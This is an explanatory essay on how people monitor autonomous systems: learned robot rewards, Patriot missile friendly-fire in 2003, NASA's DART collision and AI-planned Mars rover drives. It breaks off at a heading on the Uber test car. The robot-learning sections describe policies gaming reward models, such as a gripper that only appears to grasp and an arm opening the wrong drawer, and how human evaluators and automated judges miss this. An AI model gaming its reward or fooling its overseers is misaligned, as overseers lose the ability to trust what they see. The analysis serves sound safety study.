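If the reward model gives two clips total scores of *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability *e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂). If the first clip scores one point higher, the predicted probability is 73%. The evaluators usually answered in three to five seconds, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 of these judgements.

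The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Evaluators approved clips of this movement, the reward model learned to score it highly, and training made it more common. The method reinforces whatever looks right to the evaluator, so the robot needed no intention to deceive.

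This case is especially relevant to human monitoring because people were watching the robot and misjudged it. They lacked information about depth, which a single flat image does not provide. They could think about each clip for as long as they liked, since a simulated gripper cannot hurt anybody.

More evaluators would probably not have helped. Christiano and colleagues made a sensible allowance for slips by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but an optical illusion misleads most viewers in the same direction. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

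### Learned rewards on physical robots

Researchers now often replace the human evaluator with a model that watches video of the robot and scores its performance. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training with such a model raised the success rate on four physical tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. When people also guided the robot's practice, the success rate reached as much as 100%.

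*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a nut-assembly task whose predicted reward rose throughout training, although it never completed the task. The scoring model kept predicting success too early. A designer who compared the predicted reward with real results would notice the mismatch quickly.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it in simulation with Robometer, a reward model that estimates from eight video frames whether the robot has succeeded. The robot learned to open the middle drawer more often, but it also opened the upper drawer instead more often. For comparison, they trained other copies of the same starting policy with a reward based on the drawer's true position. They then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials per condition.

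| Policy on the physical arm | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true drawer position | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained with a corrected Robometer reward | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one, but a designer who tracked only the success rate would have been pleased with them. Wrong-drawer openings differed by 14.2 percentage points between Robometer and the true reward, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment involved one physical task and three training runs for each reward.

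Robometer also looked accurate in advance. In simulation, it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures were clumsy attempts that were easy to recognise. When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with attempts that opened the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, little better than chance.

Their explanation is that training makes an outcome more or less common depending on how its score compares with those of the robot's other attempts. In simulation, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer openings 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. In a standard idealised model of training, the probability of each attempt is multiplied by a factor proportional to *e*^(score/β), where a larger β means that training changes behaviour less. If β were 0.5 and every attempt got the average score for its type, successes would rise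 from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer openings from 14% to 23%. In the simulation, they rose to 27% and 25%. Both could increase because they replaced clumsy failures.

This reasoning led to a check that a person can do before training, by watching videos of the starting policy and labelling each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. If the reward model scores wrong-object failures above the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. The check correctly predicted the result in all nine of the team's simulated studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. It required 120 to 512 videos, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run.

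The corrected reward in the table also came from this analysis. After each simulated attempt, the program returned the other drawers to their original positions, redrew the images and used Robometer to score the new ones. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looked as if nothing had happened. A simpler rule that gave no reward whenever another drawer moved failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers too.

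*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robots, notes that each reward model's own developers report how well it resists exploitation. It proposes scoring a trained robot with a panel of judges that were not used to train it, which should expose weaknesses peculiar to one judge. Such a panel might not have exposed the drawer problem, because RoboReward-8B, a second reward model that Luo and colleagues tested, gave an average score of 0.95 both to attempts that opened the wrong drawer and to successful ones.

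### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward as computer code. In a system called Eureka, the model proposes a reward, tests it by training a simulated robot, and revises the code based on the result. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers Eureka and similar systems, uses the term sim-to-real gap for the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the physical robot. If a policy trained on such a reward did well in simulation but failed on a real robot, the failure alone would not show whether the policy had exploited a flaw in the simulator or could not cope with real motors and floors.

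*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers applied program-generated rewards to recordings of a physical robot under human remote control. Across three tasks, the rewards distinguished successful from failed recordings with an average score of about 96.5%, where 50% would be chance. But the researchers did not train a robot on these rewards in that experiment. Robometer also separated successes from failures fairly well, before and after training, yet training with it made one kind of failure more common.

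Automated evaluation is not yet reliable enough to settle such questions alone. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 systems designed to detect failures when robots handle objects. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This measure averages accuracy on successes and on failures, so random guessing would score 0.5.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A robot can still learn the wrong task after its reward is corrected, like the hospital robot that learned to seek blue doors. Researchers call this mistake goal misgeneralisation. It can be harder to notice during training than reward exploitation. The bicycle was already going in circles at that stage, whereas the hospital robot would have looked faultless.

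Robots that learn by copying demonstrations can also learn the wrong task, even though they have no reward to exploit. Many recent robots use a generalist policy, a large model trained on recordings of many robots and tasks, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) investigated why these policies sometimes ignore the instruction. Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that happened to predict the right action in training but is irrelevant to the task.

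In one experiment, researchers further trained π0, a generalist policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on a physical robot. They recorded all the demonstrations of one task from one camera position and all those of a second task from another. When they gave the robot the second task's instruction but used the first camera position, it performed the first task. The policy had learned to select the task based on the camera position instead of the instruction.

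The training data could not have ruled this out, because a policy that followed the instruction and one that relied on the camera position would have made the same movements in every demonstration. Someone watching the robot under those conditions could not have told them apart.

Xing and colleagues arranged that pairing deliberately, but they found similar patterns in ordinary data. In simulation, they tested three generalist policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a Coke can. Both tasks were in the training data, but in recordings from different laboratories, and the policies were apparently influenced more by the scene than by the instruction.

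The researchers used a measure of how much one feature reveals about another, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. For two equally large sets of recordings that share neither camera positions nor tasks, it equals:

*4 / (C + 4)*

Here *C* is the total variety within the two sets, in bits. If each set contains one camera position and one task, as in the experiment with π0, *C* is 0 and the measure is 1. If each set contains four equally common camera positions and four equally common tasks, *C* is 8 and the measure falls to one third. Sharing camera positions and tasks between the sets can reduce the measure further.

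Collecting more recordings is therefore not enough if each laboratory keeps filming its own tasks from its own angle. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) makes the same point, and adds that removing a misleading camera view also removes information the robot may need for other tasks. Xing and colleagues recommend varying the scenes within each set of recordings and making the sets overlap. They also recommend artificially altering existing recordings when new ones are impractical, which they found reduced the problem in simulation and on a physical robot.

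### From simulation to real machines

The bicycle's error would carry over to a real vehicle almost unchanged, because it comes from how the reward is calculated. A delivery robot that earned points for approaching its destination and lost none for moving away would also be rewarded for circling. Whether a real arm would flip the brick depends more on its equipment. Popov and colleagues observed that a real arm might need extra instruments to locate the bricks, and these could introduce measurement errors. The gripper's illusion requires only a camera that does not show depth, which is common on real robots.

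Failures that depend on a simulator's physics are less likely to carry over directly to real robots. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A real robot that tried this would probably fall over. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying cause still applies, since designers of real systems also rely on assumptions they never thought to check.

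The drawer experiment is the most direct evidence, because the policies learned the behaviour in simulation and repeated it on a physical arm. None of these studies shows how often such failures occur in commercial robots. Researchers have much more reason to publish a surprising failure than to publish the many rewards that worked as intended.

Whether a person would catch the failure depends on the case:

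| Behaviour | Would a viewer notice? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rides in circles | Yes, within a few circles | A plot of its path |
| Arm flips the brick | Yes, immediately | Video of the arm as well as a graph of its reward |
| Gripper only appears to grasp | Probably not from the original camera | Depth cues or a second camera |
| Arm opens the wrong drawer | Yes, if the viewer knows the instruction | A separate count of wrong-drawer openings |
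| Policy follows the camera position | No, while each task keeps its usual camera position | A test that swaps the camera positions |

Robots are easiest to monitor during training and testing, when people can replay an attempt, add a camera or change the scene without putting anyone at risk. Many robots stop learning before they enter service, so a flaw that survives testing remains in the policy until somebody retrains or replaces it. The flaw might first become visible at work, after somebody moves a camera, and the person monitoring the robot might have only seconds to realise that it is skilfully carrying out the wrong task.

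## The Patriot missile system, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Crews were on duty both times and had between a few seconds and a minute to realise that the object shown on their screens as a missile was an aircraft.

Patriot fits the definition of a robot in its automatic mode, when it tracks objects by radar, selects targets and fires without a person ordering each shot.

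### How a battery selects and fires at a target

According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a typical battery has a radar, an engagement control station, several launchers and some support vehicles. Two operators work in the control station, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

The radar tracks each object in the sky, and software compares its flight path with stored criteria for aircraft and various kinds of missile. The battery also sends a radio signal to the object, and friendly aircraft carry equipment that replies with an identifying code. This system is called identification friend or foe (IFF). The software then shows the object on the operators' screen as a symbol for the type it has assigned.

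*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what happens next in each of Patriot's two modes. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot and similar systems for the US Army for more than 35 years.

| Stage | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Software assigns a type, and the crew can compare it with outside information. | The same |
| Decision to fire | Nothing happens unless an operator authorises the shot. | The system fires unless an operator stops it. |
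| Missile in flight | An operator can abort it. | The same |

The two modes correspond to levels 4a and 4b on the PACT scale, so the human is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. The Army therefore initially told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles and crews had too little time to manage each interception themselves.

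The US Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War very confident in Patriot's automatic mode, but the evidence for that confidence was disputed. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, notes that according to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, while a congressional report put the overall figure at less than 9%.

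### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. They saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, received no answer to their identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, and fired in self-defence, killing both men aboard the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) named them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

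The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. It traced the classification to the system's programmed criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

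Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have caught the mistake, but there were problems with both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The navigator had checked the switches and had no reason to think anything was wrong. The battery could send the encrypted signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have saved the Tornado if a power failure had stopped all its replies.

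The battery also had limited information from elsewhere. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

According to the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the inquiry's is probably the better guide to the time available, because the inquiry had witness statements from both countries. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, although it is hard to recommend waiting to people who believe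 a missile is about to hit them.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode. If so, a human approved the shot.

### The US Navy F/A-18

On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar, but nobody died.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody switched a launcher back to "ready". Hawley believes commanders wanted a second check before each launch.

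On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when Patriot equipment reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired, and White was killed. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush.

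In Hawley's reconstruction, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the Patriot missile flew towards it. This type of missile switches to its own seeker as it nears its target, and in this case the seeker detected White's aircraft.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded instead that two batteries and the headquarters had mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile (The Washington Post, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004). One battery reported it, the headquarters accepted the report, and seconds later a second battery detected the same supposed missile. Each site's report made the others more confident, and the headquarters ordered two launches. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had travelled with a Patriot battery, also found evidence that friendly aircraft appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles.

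Hawley's account explains more, and his team read the Army's inquiry documents, but Scharre notes that investigators never established why the missile hit the jet. On either account, the second battery's agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference or software flaw could have misled both batteries.

The sources also differ over blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, although the published summary did not say how. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

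### Why the crews did not stop the launches

The shortage of time only partly explains why the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado. A minute was long enough for the crew to see a symbol and press a button, but they had no way to find out that the symbol was wrong.

Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. A crew with good independent information might catch nine in ten of these mistakes, reducing the risk to one flight in 100,000. A crew that sees only the software's symbol cannot catch any, however alert it is, so the risk stays at one in 10,000.

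Even that error rate would have caused trouble in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. One mistake in 10,000 flights would have produced about four false missile warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third would have been false. In fact, two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units (18%) were mistakes. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but the crews encountered far more friendly aircraft than missiles.

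The Defense Science Board also found that IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared much less information than people tended to assume. A battery's closest link was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

Training made the lack of information more dangerous. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but Hawley found that operator training did not cover this. Operators who had never seen the software make a mistake had little reason to suspect one during an attack. Crews practised fixed routines, which Army investigators criticised as "rote drills", and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

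Long quiet periods added to the problem. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootings, described a crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Attention drifts during such periods, an effect that psychologists call "automation complacency" and have measured in experiments.

Hawley had warned the Army about most of this in a 1992 paper. After the shootings, one of the investigation's technical specialists told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

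### Better crews or unavoidable accidents?

One response is to improve the crews and their equipment. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the battery, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing IFF and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Hawley's team called for greater expertise rather than more hours of the same training. Experts can work through confusing situations that no drill covers, but they need years of practice on difficult cases to develop that ability.

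The Army adopted some of these ideas. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a new control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. This separates preparing to fire from agreeing to fire, so "ready" is no longer ambiguous. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the software's classifications. But by 2017, according to Hawley, courses were not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

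Results since then have been discouraging but hard to interpret. Hawley reported in 2007 that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in a test of software intended to fix many of the problems. However, the test crews had not met their training objectives, so the result does not show that well-trained crews would also have failed. A 2026 friendly-fire incident in Kuwait is also inconclusive. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported that most people suspected a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

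CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, a shipborne air defence system, and argues that training and doctrine can make crews more or less inclined to trust a machine too much. The Navy had its own disaster in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, misread an Iranian airliner as descending and shot it down with 290 people on board. *Meaning-less Human Control* notes that the captain of a nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data and did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. Human judgement can evidently work under such pressure, even with less advanced equipment.

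*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), is more pessimistic. It argues that teams of people and machines cannot by themselves prevent accidents with autonomous weapons. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are rare but, over a long enough period, inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In such systems, parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot see (complexity), and a failure spreads before anyone has time to correct it (tight coupling).

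A human supervisor does not remove either property. The supervisor is supposed to handle situations the designers did not expect, but the machine's behaviour is hardest to understand in those situations. Extra safeguards can make matters worse, because each one adds new interactions. UNIDIR's paper does not discuss Patriot, but the F/A-18 shooting fits its argument about safeguards well. Commanders introduced standby as a safeguard, but because of it, a routine order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

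UNIDIR also warns that operators may become scapegoats for machines they could not reasonably understand or control. It does not think governments can leave safety to designers and crews, and wants them to decide which uses of autonomous weapons are acceptable.

The theory is limited as a guide to policy because it predicts that accidents are inevitable but not how often they will happen. Training that cut mistaken shootings by 90% would be worth having, even though some would still be inevitable over a long enough period. Hawley agrees with more of UNIDIR's case than his recommendations might suggest. He calls the Patriot shootings normal accidents, and thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He and UNIDIR disagree mostly about whether the risk that remains after better training is low enough to accept.

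Scharre also argues that human supervision can limit the number of accidents. A fully autonomous Patriot with the same flaw might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. This is plausible, but effective control came slowly in 2003. Commanders changed the procedures after the Tornado was lost, but a second aircraft was shot down under the new procedures. The Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission only after this second loss.

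### Why Patriot cannot always wait for approval

That last decision would have prevented further mistakes of this kind, but Hawley writes that it "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before a distant headquarters can approve a shot. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the effect of the delay was never seen. Before the decision, the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

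Approval is even less practical when many missiles arrive in quick succession. Suppose a new missile appears every two seconds, the battery must fire within ten seconds of each appearance, and an operator takes four seconds to approve a shot. If the operator deals with them in order, the fourth approval comes just in time, the fifth is two seconds late, and the delay grows with each missile after that. A well-trained operator might need only three seconds, but would still miss the deadline from the ninth missile on.

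Letting Patriot fire automatically at missiles but requiring approval for aircraft would not have saved either aircraft in 2003, because the software had classified both as missiles. A person has to decide when to allow automatic fire, using information that does not depend on that classification, such as how many missiles the enemy has been firing and how many friendly aircraft are nearby. In Iraq, with nine ballistic missiles in a month, commanders could have made that decision hours in advance. The decision would be much harder in the kind of war the Defense Science Board expected next, where Patriot would have to handle missiles and aircraft at the same time.

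## The DART spacecraft, 2005

In April 2005, NASA's autonomous DART spacecraft hit another satellite. Ground staff had seen signs of trouble more than ten hours earlier, but they had no way to send the spacecraft a command. The Patriot crews, by contrast, could stop a launch but had little time to decide.

The Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) spacecraft was 1.8 metres long and weighed 363 kilograms. It had 24 hours to find MUBLCOM, a retired military communications satellite, approach to within five metres, back away, fly around it and then repeat much of the sequence. Astronauts had piloted NASA's earlier rendezvous missions. NASA's press kit, *Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology* (2005), described DART's "mission manager" software as a replacement for ground control that could skip events, change their order and replan the mission.

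NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains that the designers left out a command link because they considered this "philosophically consistent" with demonstrating autonomy. Kridler (2005) reported in *NASA Tracks Navigation Errors, Fuel Shortage in DART Rendezvous Mission* that DART had limited ability to communicate or fix problems in flight because this made the mission cheaper.

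### An error that kept coming back

DART's software constantly estimated the spacecraft's position and speed and compared these estimates with measurements from its sensors. If the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimates and started again from the main GPS receiver's measurements. This reset was meant to clear any error, but the receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so every reset introduced a new one. The estimates drifted away from the measurements again, and the software reset itself about once every three minutes throughout the mission.

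An uncorrected velocity error of 0.6 metres per second adds up to a position error of 108 metres in three minutes. Position measurements should have kept the position error much smaller. A setting called the gain determined how much each measurement corrected the estimate, and engineers had lowered it late in development.

A simplified example with invented settings shows why this mattered. Suppose the software corrects its position once a second by a share *g* of the difference between estimate and measurement, while the velocity error stays at 0.6 metres per second. The position error, in metres, then levels off at:

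*0.6 × (1 − g) / g*

If *g* is 10%, the error never exceeds 5.4 metres. If *g* is 1%, it climbs towards 59.4 metres. With a reset limit of 50 metres, the higher gain would never cause a reset, while the lower one would cause one about every three minutes. The real software was more complicated, but the investigators found the same pattern in the pre-flight test data. The original, higher gain would have broken the cycle of resets.

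The false estimates also wasted fuel, because DART kept firing its thrusters to correct deviations that were not real. According to Kridler, it had started with enough fuel to perform all its manoeuvres twice, plus a 30% margin. Before DART completed its first close approach, its software reported that the fuel had run out. This was partly a mistake, because the software overestimated how fast DART was using fuel, and about 30% remained in the tank. The investigators calculated that the remainder would have kept the mission going for only minutes longer.

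### The missed waypoint and the collision

For the final approach, DART carried a sensor that bounced laser light off reflectors on MUBLCOM. At longer distances, the sensor gave only the direction of the target. Within about 200 metres, it could also measure the distance. However, the software would switch it to this mode only after DART flew through a waypoint, an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, 200 metres behind MUBLCOM.

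DART missed the sphere by less than two metres, so the sensor stayed in its direction-only mode. DART would have entered a sphere with a radius of 8.3 metres. It was steering accurately towards MUBLCOM but relying on faulty GPS-based estimates of the distance.

A collision avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same navigation data as the guidance system. When DART hit MUBLCOM at about 1.5 metres per second, its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and moving away at 0.3 metres per second. Like the second Patriot battery that seemed to confirm a missile, the collision avoidance system could not correct the error because it shared it.

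Neither spacecraft appeared to suffer significant damage. MUBLCOM restarted itself and resumed operating in a slightly higher orbit, and DART departed as programmed.

Of the five sources of unintended behaviour, an inaccurate sensor started the problem, and specification errors made it serious. The rules for resetting the estimates, switching the laser sensor and avoiding a collision all relied on better navigation data than the spacecraft had.

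### What the ground staff could see

DART sent data only when it passed over certain ground stations. Spaceflight Now's *NASA autopilot test suffers crippling flaw* (2005) reports that engineers often waited 30 to 60 minutes for the next batch.

| Time after launch | What happened | What ground staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 minutes | DART passed over a station in Antarctica. | Navigation errors were larger than expected. |
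| About 8 hours | DART began its approach from 40 kilometres behind MUBLCOM. | It was using far too much fuel. |
| Just under 11 hours | DART hit MUBLCOM. | They did not know about the collision. |
| 3 minutes 49 seconds after the collision | DART began its programmed departure. | They believed it had stopped about 100 metres short. |
| Five days | Controllers at Orbital Sciences, which had built both spacecraft, noticed that MUBLCOM's orbit had changed. | NASA learned that there might have been a collision. |

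NASA confirmed the collision on 22 April, a week after launch (Berger, 2005, *Fender Bender*). *DART AVGS Performance*, by Howard and Bryan, describes how engineers later reconstructed the impact from the spots of reflected light the laser sensor had recorded. They calculated a speed of about 1.4 metres per second, close to the investigators' figure.

A command link might not have saved the mission. Spaceflight Now pointed out that DART's batteries lasted only 24 hours, which left little time to find and repair the fault. But staff could have ordered DART to retreat without knowing what was wrong. They probably had two hours or more between the first signs of excessive fuel use and the collision, enough for several passes over ground stations.

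They would have needed to act early, though, because at 1.5 metres per second DART would cover the last 200 metres in just over two minutes, much less than a typical gap in contact. Waiting was also understandable, because high fuel use suggested that the mission would end early, not that DART would hit anything. So they met one of the three conditions for effective monitoring, noticing the problem, well before they could have met another, understanding it.

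### Late changes and weak tests

Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, told reporters that there was no single cause and that the mission "almost worked", according to SpaceNews (2006). The investigators found that removing any one of the immediate causes would have prevented the mishap. Several of these causes came from software changes that the team had not documented or tested properly.

One change made the software use the GPS receiver's velocity reading after a reset. Most of the team did not know about this change and thought the reading was unused, so the people testing the receiver saw no need to correct its velocity error. The simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly, so the simulations could not reveal the problem, although the press kit had said that the system had been through "thousands of possible scenarios".

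After correcting a missing unit conversion in a simulation, engineers lowered the gain to improve the simulated approach. By then the launch was close, and the team did not test the new setting with the flight hardware and software. The investigators blamed schedule pressure and concluded that adequate testing would have revealed the problem.

The investigators also criticised the team for rejecting expert advice and for studying what would happen if a navigation component failed completely but not if it became less accurate. They recommended that simulations meet the same standards as flight software, and that future spacecraft of this kind have a collision sensor independent of their main navigation sensors.

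The overview does not list the missing command link among the root causes or recommend adding one. That omission is reasonable if the purpose was to test full autonomy, but the lack of a link made the quality of the software and its safeguards much more important. NASA had originally accepted DART as a cheap, high-risk experiment. The investigators found that the mission became more important over the years, but NASA did not adjust its risk management to match.

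When nobody can intervene during a mission, checks beforehand and a reliable safe state have to replace the human monitor. DART had a safe state, a manoeuvre to fly away and lower its orbit, but low fuel triggered it only after the collision. At one reset every three minutes, DART went through roughly 200 resets before the mission ended. A rule to back away after five consecutive resets would not have required diagnosing the fault, but the retreat would have had to work without accurate GPS-based estimates.

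Two years later, the Orbital Express mission had both an effective safe state and help from the ground. According to a statement from the US defence research agency, published in *DARPA’s Orbital Express Encounters Serious Sensor Flight Computer Anomaly* (Cowing, 2007), the agency's ASTRO spacecraft was ten metres from its target when its sensor computer failed. Onboard fault protection immediately moved it to a holding point 120 metres away. The two spacecraft later drifted almost four miles apart, but Spaceflight Now reports that controllers worked out a route back and ASTRO then docked by itself. ASTRO might not have coped with DART's fault, because a slightly wrong velocity is harder to detect than a serious computer failure.

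### Why rovers cannot have a live monitor

DART was only about 760 kilometres above the Earth, a distance a radio signal can cover in a few thousandths of a second. Relay satellites might have provided nearly continuous contact. DART's designers could have let someone control the spacecraft in real time, but the designers of Mars rovers do not have this option.

Mars was about 362 million kilometres away when NASA's Perseverance rover made two drives in December 2025, so a signal took about 20 minutes to reach it. On one of these drives, the rover covered 246 metres in two and a half hours. At that average speed, it would travel another 66 metres between photographing a hazard and receiving an order from Earth to stop, even if somebody replied instantly. (Delays in remote help for driverless cars are far shorter, but cars also move much faster.)

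Contact is also intermittent. More than 40 missions share the 14 large antennas of the Deep Space Network, and a scheduling team divides up the antenna time (NASA, 2026). *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) concludes that long command cycles make continuous human supervision of rovers impractical and expensive.

People therefore do most of their supervision before the rover moves. They study images of the terrain and the rover's condition, choose waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, check the commands and send them. The rover's AutoNav system steers around obstacles between waypoints. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. If the rover finds no safe path or exceeds an onboard limit, such as its maximum tilt,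 it stops and waits for instructions.

Stopping is a much better safe state for a rover than for a spacecraft. A parked rover usually stays where it is and can wait while people study what went wrong, whereas two spacecraft close together can drift into each other.

Even so, neither AutoNav nor an automatic stop can handle every hazard. *Learning to Drive on Mars* points out that AutoNav's maps describe the shape of the ground but do not fully capture the risk of slipping. In 2009, the Spirit rover drove into soft sand and never got out.

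### The AI-planned drives

JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, announced in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, had planned the two drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, which covered 210 and 246 metres. Claude examined orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and chose the waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own plan, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

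Engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions, before sending anything to Mars. They also reviewed the route. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the rover's drivers divided that part of the route into shorter segments. JPL announced that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", but people checked and adjusted it before the rover moved.

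Anthropic says that only minor changes were necessary, and JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude this way could halve planning time. Both organisations had an interest in the demonstration's success, and two drives are too few to show how often the method would miss a serious hazard. The number of variables is also less reassuring than it sounds because, as DART showed, a simulation can check many things and still miss an error in its own assumptions. The people who corrected Claude's route had different pictures of the ground.

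Advance checks also become less specific as rovers make more of their own decisions. In *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) describe new software that lets Perseverance adjust its schedule on the spot to save time and energy. People on Earth can check the limits on these adjustments in advance, but not the exact schedule.

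## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

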